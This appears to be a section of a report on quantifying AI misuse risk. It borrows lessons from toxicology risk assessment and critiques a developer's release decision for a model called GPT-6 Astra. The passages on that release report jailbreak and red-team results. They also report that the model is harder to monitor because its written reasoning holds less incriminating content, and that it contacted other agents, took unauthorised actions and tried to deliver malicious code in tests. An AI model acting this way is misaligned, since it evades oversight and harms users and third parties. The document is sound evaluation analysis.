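Multiplying averages gives too low an answer when two terms rise together. Suppose that for 11 months people make attempts at a rate of 1,000 a year and get past the safeguards 0.1% of the time. Then someone publishes a jailbreak, and for one month the rate of attempts rises to 10,000 a year and the success rate to 10%. Attackers get past the safeguards about 84 times that year. An assessor who multiplied the year's 1,750 attempts by the average monthly success rate of 0.925% would expect about 16.

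Attackers also look for badly defended companies, so undefended networks may be more common among their targets than among companies in general. If the safeguards are strong, some attackers will switch to an open model such as GLM-5.3, and the total for this product will fall by more than the harm to the world does. The total also includes attacks that would have succeeded without the model, which the assessor has to subtract to find the added harm.

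Rare disasters need a separate line in the report. A one-in-1,000 chance each year of a worm that causes $10 billion of damage adds $10 million a year to the expected harm, more than five times the middle estimate for ordinary attacks. The assessor could learn almost nothing about whether that chance was right from several years without such a worm. The calculation also leaves out the other routes to an unprotected model.

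### Whether the number means anything

Some statisticians think calculations like this should not be done at all. Freedman and Zeisel (1988), in *From Mouse-to-Man*, concluded that numerical estimates of human cancer risk "seem well beyond the scope of the scientifically possible", even with good animal data. They began with a simplified risk assessment for the insecticide DDT, using a model in which a single event can start a cancer, and then reviewed the more elaborate models that toxicologists had proposed. The models gave substantially different risks at low doses, and Freedman and Zeisel found no sound biological or statistical reason to choose one over another.

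This is a more serious objection than imprecision in the estimates. The low and high values in the invented case describe uncertainty about the terms of a formula. If nobody can justify the formula, a wide range is no more trustworthy than a single number, because the true value may lie outside it.

Freedman and Zeisel also criticised the experiments. They wanted laboratories to assign animals to groups at random, keep pathologists from knowing which animals had received the chemical, and use statistical methods that allow for the number of tumour types examined. If researchers check 20 independent types at the 5% level, a harmless chemical has a 64% chance of producing at least one significant result.

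The journal printed replies with the article. Breslow (1988), in the subtitle of *Risk Assessment*, asked whether risk assessment was science or policy. Haseman (1988), who wrote *Comment*, was a statistician at the federal institute that housed the government's rodent testing programme. He had already studied the problem of multiple tumour types, and in 1983 calculated a false-positive rate of only about 7% to 8% for the government's studies, using a rule that approximated how scientists judged them. The rule required stronger evidence for common tumours than for rare ones, and many tumour types are so rare that chance seldom produces a significant increase. His calculation is a good answer to the worry about false alarms, but it doesn't help anyone choose a curve for low doses.

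Breslow's question suggests a different defence, which is that a regulator has to permit a chemical or restrict it, and doing nothing is also a decision. Freedman and Zeisel's own position leaves room for action, since they thought a chemical that caused cancer in a well-run animal experiment deserved some suspicion. But a regulator with hundreds of suspect chemicals can't decide from suspicion alone which to deal with first.

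In *Concordance between rats and mice in bioassays for carcinogenesis*, Lin, Gold and Freedman (1995) later checked one part of the extrapolation by comparing mice with rats, because data on people are too limited to verify most predictions from rodents. Results for the two species agreed for about 75% of chemicals. Because each experiment can be wrong, the true rate of agreement could have been anything from 20% to 100%.

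AI assessors can measure how often the safeguards fail, but the number of attackers and the damage they would do are as hard to verify as any estimate in toxicology. The product of these estimates can therefore help assessors decide which term to study or reduce, and compare two versions of a safeguard when the other terms stay the same. It only weakly supports a claim that a model will cause less than some fixed amount of harm.

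### Default assumptions and reasons to depart from them

Regulators had to act without settling this dispute. In *Strategies for Improving Risk Assessment* (1994), a National Research Council committee separated uncertainty about a quantity, such as how much of a pollutant a factory emits, from uncertainty about which model is correct. Data can often narrow the first kind to a range. For the second, the committee supported the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) practice of announcing default assumptions in advance.

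The committee warned that without defaults, assessors might pick a model for each chemical according to whether regulating it was politically feasible. A default also determines who has to produce evidence. Under EPA's linear default, for example, a manufacturer who believed in a threshold had to demonstrate one. The committee suggested that if the evidence made a threshold plausible but didn't establish it, assessors should keep the default estimate and tell the decision-maker about the alternative, the reasons for it and how much it would change the result.

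The committee wanted EPA to state what evidence would justify departing from a default, but couldn't agree on the underlying principle. Finkel (1994) argued in *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults* for assumptions that are scientifically plausible and also unlikely to underestimate the risk. Other members preferred the estimate most likely to be true. *Default and Inference Options* (Wilson, 1998) described a similar division among risk analysts. Some wanted protective defaults that only substantial evidence could displace, while others wanted scientific defaults that an analyst could replace with whatever information was available. Wilson thought both had a use.

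Cautious defaults mix policy with science and make it hard to distinguish serious hazards from trivial ones, according to a critique that the Cato Institute published in 1991. Suppose two chemicals are equally dangerous, and three default assumptions each overstate the risk threefold. If researchers have replaced all three with data for one chemical and none for the other, the less studied chemical will look 27 times as dangerous.

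In 2009 another Council committee recommended that EPA keep its defaults and depart from one only when the alternative is clearly superior. It also advised matching the effort spent analyzing uncertainty to the decision. In the invented case, a decision-maker who would accept up to $1 billion a year needs no further analysis of ordinary attacks, but one whose limit is $10 million does, because the range includes values above and below that limit.

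AI developers have no agreed defaults, but the evidence in earlier sections supports several.

| What is unknown | Default | Evidence that would justify a departure |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of an untested safeguard | It has none | Tests with the safeguard on, alongside the others, using new attacks |
| Whether a test score carries over to real tasks | It carries over in full | A trial with similar users, tasks and models |
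| Whether unusual test conditions caused bad behaviour | The behaviour can also occur in use | An experiment showing that it needs a condition absent from use |
| An ability that nobody has tested | The model may have it | A test with serious elicitation, or clear failure at an easier version of the task |

These defaults lean towards caution, so a report should give the result without them where another assumption is also plausible. Otherwise the decision-maker can't tell how much of the estimated risk comes from evidence and how much from the defaults.

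### Dioxin slides and the cost of being wrong

The amount of evidence a conclusion needs depends partly on what happens if it is wrong. Philosophers call the chance of such an error inductive risk. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas showed how it arises even when a pathologist looks at a slide.

In 1978 Richard Kociba and colleagues at Dow Chemical published a two-year study of rats fed dioxin, a toxic by-product of several industrial processes. Robert Squire re-examined the liver slides for EPA in 1980, and a panel of pathologists did so for the paper industry in 1990. Of 50 female rats given the middle dose, Kociba's team counted 18 with liver tumours or suspicious nodules, Squire counted 27, and the panel counted nine with tumours. Part of the gap comes from the panel's newer criteria rather than from different values, but many slides were hard to classify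 under any criteria.

Douglas argued that someone classifying a borderline slide should consider both possible mistakes. Calling harmless tissue a tumour may lead to needlessly strict regulation, while missing a tumour may leave people exposed to a carcinogen. If missing a tumour is nine times as bad as a false alarm, it makes sense to count a slide as a tumour whenever the chance that it shows one is above 10%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the cut-off is 50%.

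The main objection is that scientists have no special authority to decide which mistake is worse. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued in 1956 that they should report probabilities and let others decide how to act on them. In an appendix to the 1994 National Academies report, Roger McClellan and Warner North took the related view that value judgments about caution belong mainly to the officials who manage risks, and that officials who override a cautious default should label the change as policy, not science.

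Douglas replied that some of these choices come too early to hand over. A pathologist decides what to count before anyone calculates a probability of cancer. In *Good Science, Bad Regulation, and Toxic Risk Assessment*, Latin also criticised the sharp division between scientific assessment and political management, because policy inevitably affects how assessors deal with scientific uncertainty.

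Reporting the borderline cases separately is a partial solution that both sides can accept. A regulator could then calculate the risk twice, counting those slides first as tumours and then as harmless. SecureBio did something similar when it tested a helpful-only version of GPT-6 Astra on getting round DNA-order screening. According to OpenAI, one response was the first SecureBio had seen to earn full marks on both scoring criteria, but its experts doubted that the method was efficient and reliable enough to work in practice. A reader who knows both facts can decide how seriously to take the response, instead of having to accept a grader's pass or fail.

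If missing a dangerous ability would be much worse than overestimating one, capability levels and safeguards also need different standards of proof. Fairly weak evidence is enough to rate a model as dangerous, but a developer needs strong evidence before concluding that its safeguards are sufficient.

### OpenAI's decision to release GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, two days after rating it Critical in cybersecurity and judging its safeguards sufficient. The decision depended on five inferences.

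| Inference | Main published evidence | What outsiders can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Astra is Critical in cybersecurity | Working exploits against a browser and an operating system | Which products, how OpenAI configured them, and how the exploits worked |
| Malicious users will not get its most dangerous help | More refusals, and no serious jailbreak found by four outside companies | How many attempts the companies made, and how many jailbreaks OpenAI found itself |
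| Astra will rarely cause serious harm unasked | No attacks on the honeypots, and fewer severe flags in simulated staff work | The original conversations and how accurately OpenAI graded them |
| Monitoring will catch most of what remains | Tests with planted targets and sabotage tasks | The alarm thresholds, and how many real cases the monitor misses |
| The remaining risk is low enough | A public summary of an internal safeguards report | The full report, and how much risk OpenAI was willing to accept |

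The evidence for the Critical rating includes a test in which OpenAI told Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software, with up to 64 copies working as assistants. Human experts monitored the test for safety but couldn't offer ideas. Astra broke into a browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that this build lacked some of the protections in the public version. Adapting the exploit to the official release took another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account within 12 hours.

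Two successes don't establish that a model can do this to "many" hardened systems, as OpenAI's definition requires. In Irregular's tests, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the seven in the hardest category. The rating was still sound, because an unnecessary Critical rating would have caused OpenAI some delay and its customers some inconvenience, while a rating that was too low could have put a dangerous model on sale with weaker protections. OpenAI had a good reason to withhold the details, because the flaws might still have been unpatched.

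The evidence on misuse is harder to interpret. Previously reported jailbreaks and systematic variations on them produced no working exploits on ExploitBench. OpenAI's searches for new methods did find jailbreaks that got help with exploit development, and the company added protections against them. One part of these searches used about 200,000 hours on high-end chips, not counting the attacking models. The four outside companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. But OpenAI didn't publish the number of attempts, so readers can't use the rule of three to calculate how high the true success rate could be.

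The companies' cybersecurity tests also judged a jailbreak largely by whether the model could still write exploits. OpenAI's own documents describe the threat more broadly, to include users who combine permitted steps across several sessions, accounts and products. A jailbreak that didn't help with writing exploits might still help someone plan an intrusion or move through a network.

Stronger safeguards don't necessarily mean lower risk, because the newer model is also more capable. Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of OpenAI's cyber jailbreak prompts, compared with 41% for Sol. In a test on software resembling parts of OpenAI's internal systems, Astra broke 10 of 22 targets and Sol broke one. Multiplying each model's failure rate by its success rate gives 1.9% for Sol and 3.9% for Astra, about double. If Irregular's 226 challenges are used to measure ability instead, the product falls by about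 half, from 6.2% to 3.2%. Neither product estimates real risk, because both leave out the classifiers and OpenAI designed the prompts to beat earlier models, which makes Sol look worse. The published numbers don't show whether the risk from misuse rose or fell.

Astra may also look better behaved than Sol partly because it is harder for OpenAI to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. The monitor relied on that reasoning when it flagged 34 severe cases for Astra and 73 for Sol in simulated work. If it caught Astra's bad actions at half the rate it caught Sol's, the two models would have misbehaved about equally often.

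Other evidence suggests that at least some of the improvement is real. In one test, OpenAI gave models a chance to find a message board like the one behind the Hugging Face break-in. When Sol found the board, it tried to communicate with other apparent agents in 84% of runs and took a specified unauthorised action in 52%. When Astra found it, it tried to communicate in 27% of runs and never took the unauthorised action. On 9 September OpenAI added a warning to the system card that not observing failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. The institute's simulations support that warning, since Astra tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders in 32% of runs.

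For the last inference, OpenAI wrote that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". It named the disasters it had considered, including a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of industrial control systems and a multibillion-dollar intrusion into the financial system. An internal advisory group made a recommendation, and the company's leaders decided. OpenAI gave no probability for any of the disasters and no maximum acceptable risk, so a reader can't tell whether the decision was close or what result would have stopped the release.

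OpenAI withheld parts of the safeguards report because they could help attackers. It is reasonable to hide how the filters work for that reason, but publishing the level of risk OpenAI accepted would help attackers little. Outside reviewers could also read the full report in confidence, as selected experts did with OpenAI's scenarios for biological attacks. Independent review is particularly valuable here because OpenAI earns money from a release, while much of the harm from a mistake would fall on people who never agreed to the risk.

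Delaying or restricting a release has downsides too. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI acknowledged its limits would also block some legitimate defensive work. Releasing the general model but restricting its most advanced cyber functions was still more sensible than treating release as all or nothing.

The published evidence supports the Critical rating better than it supports the release. It shows that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and that several groups of testers had found no serious weakness in them, but not how much risk remained. The higher standard of proof should apply to that question.

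### What a sound report must state

1. The model version, users, protections and type of harm that the judgment covers.
2. Which safeguards the testers removed, which they left on, and what tools, attempts and money they used.
3. The number of successes and attempts with safeguards off, with them on, and in the important combinations between.
4. What the testers did to find out whether the test conditions caused the result.
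5. Each default assumption, and the evidence for any departure from it.
6. Low and high values for each term in the estimate, which term matters most, and what the calculation leaves out.
7. A separate estimate for each route to harm, including the developer's own tests.
8. How much risk the decision-maker accepts, who made the decision, who would bear the harm, and any dissent.
9. What new evidence would reverse the decision, and who will look for it after release.
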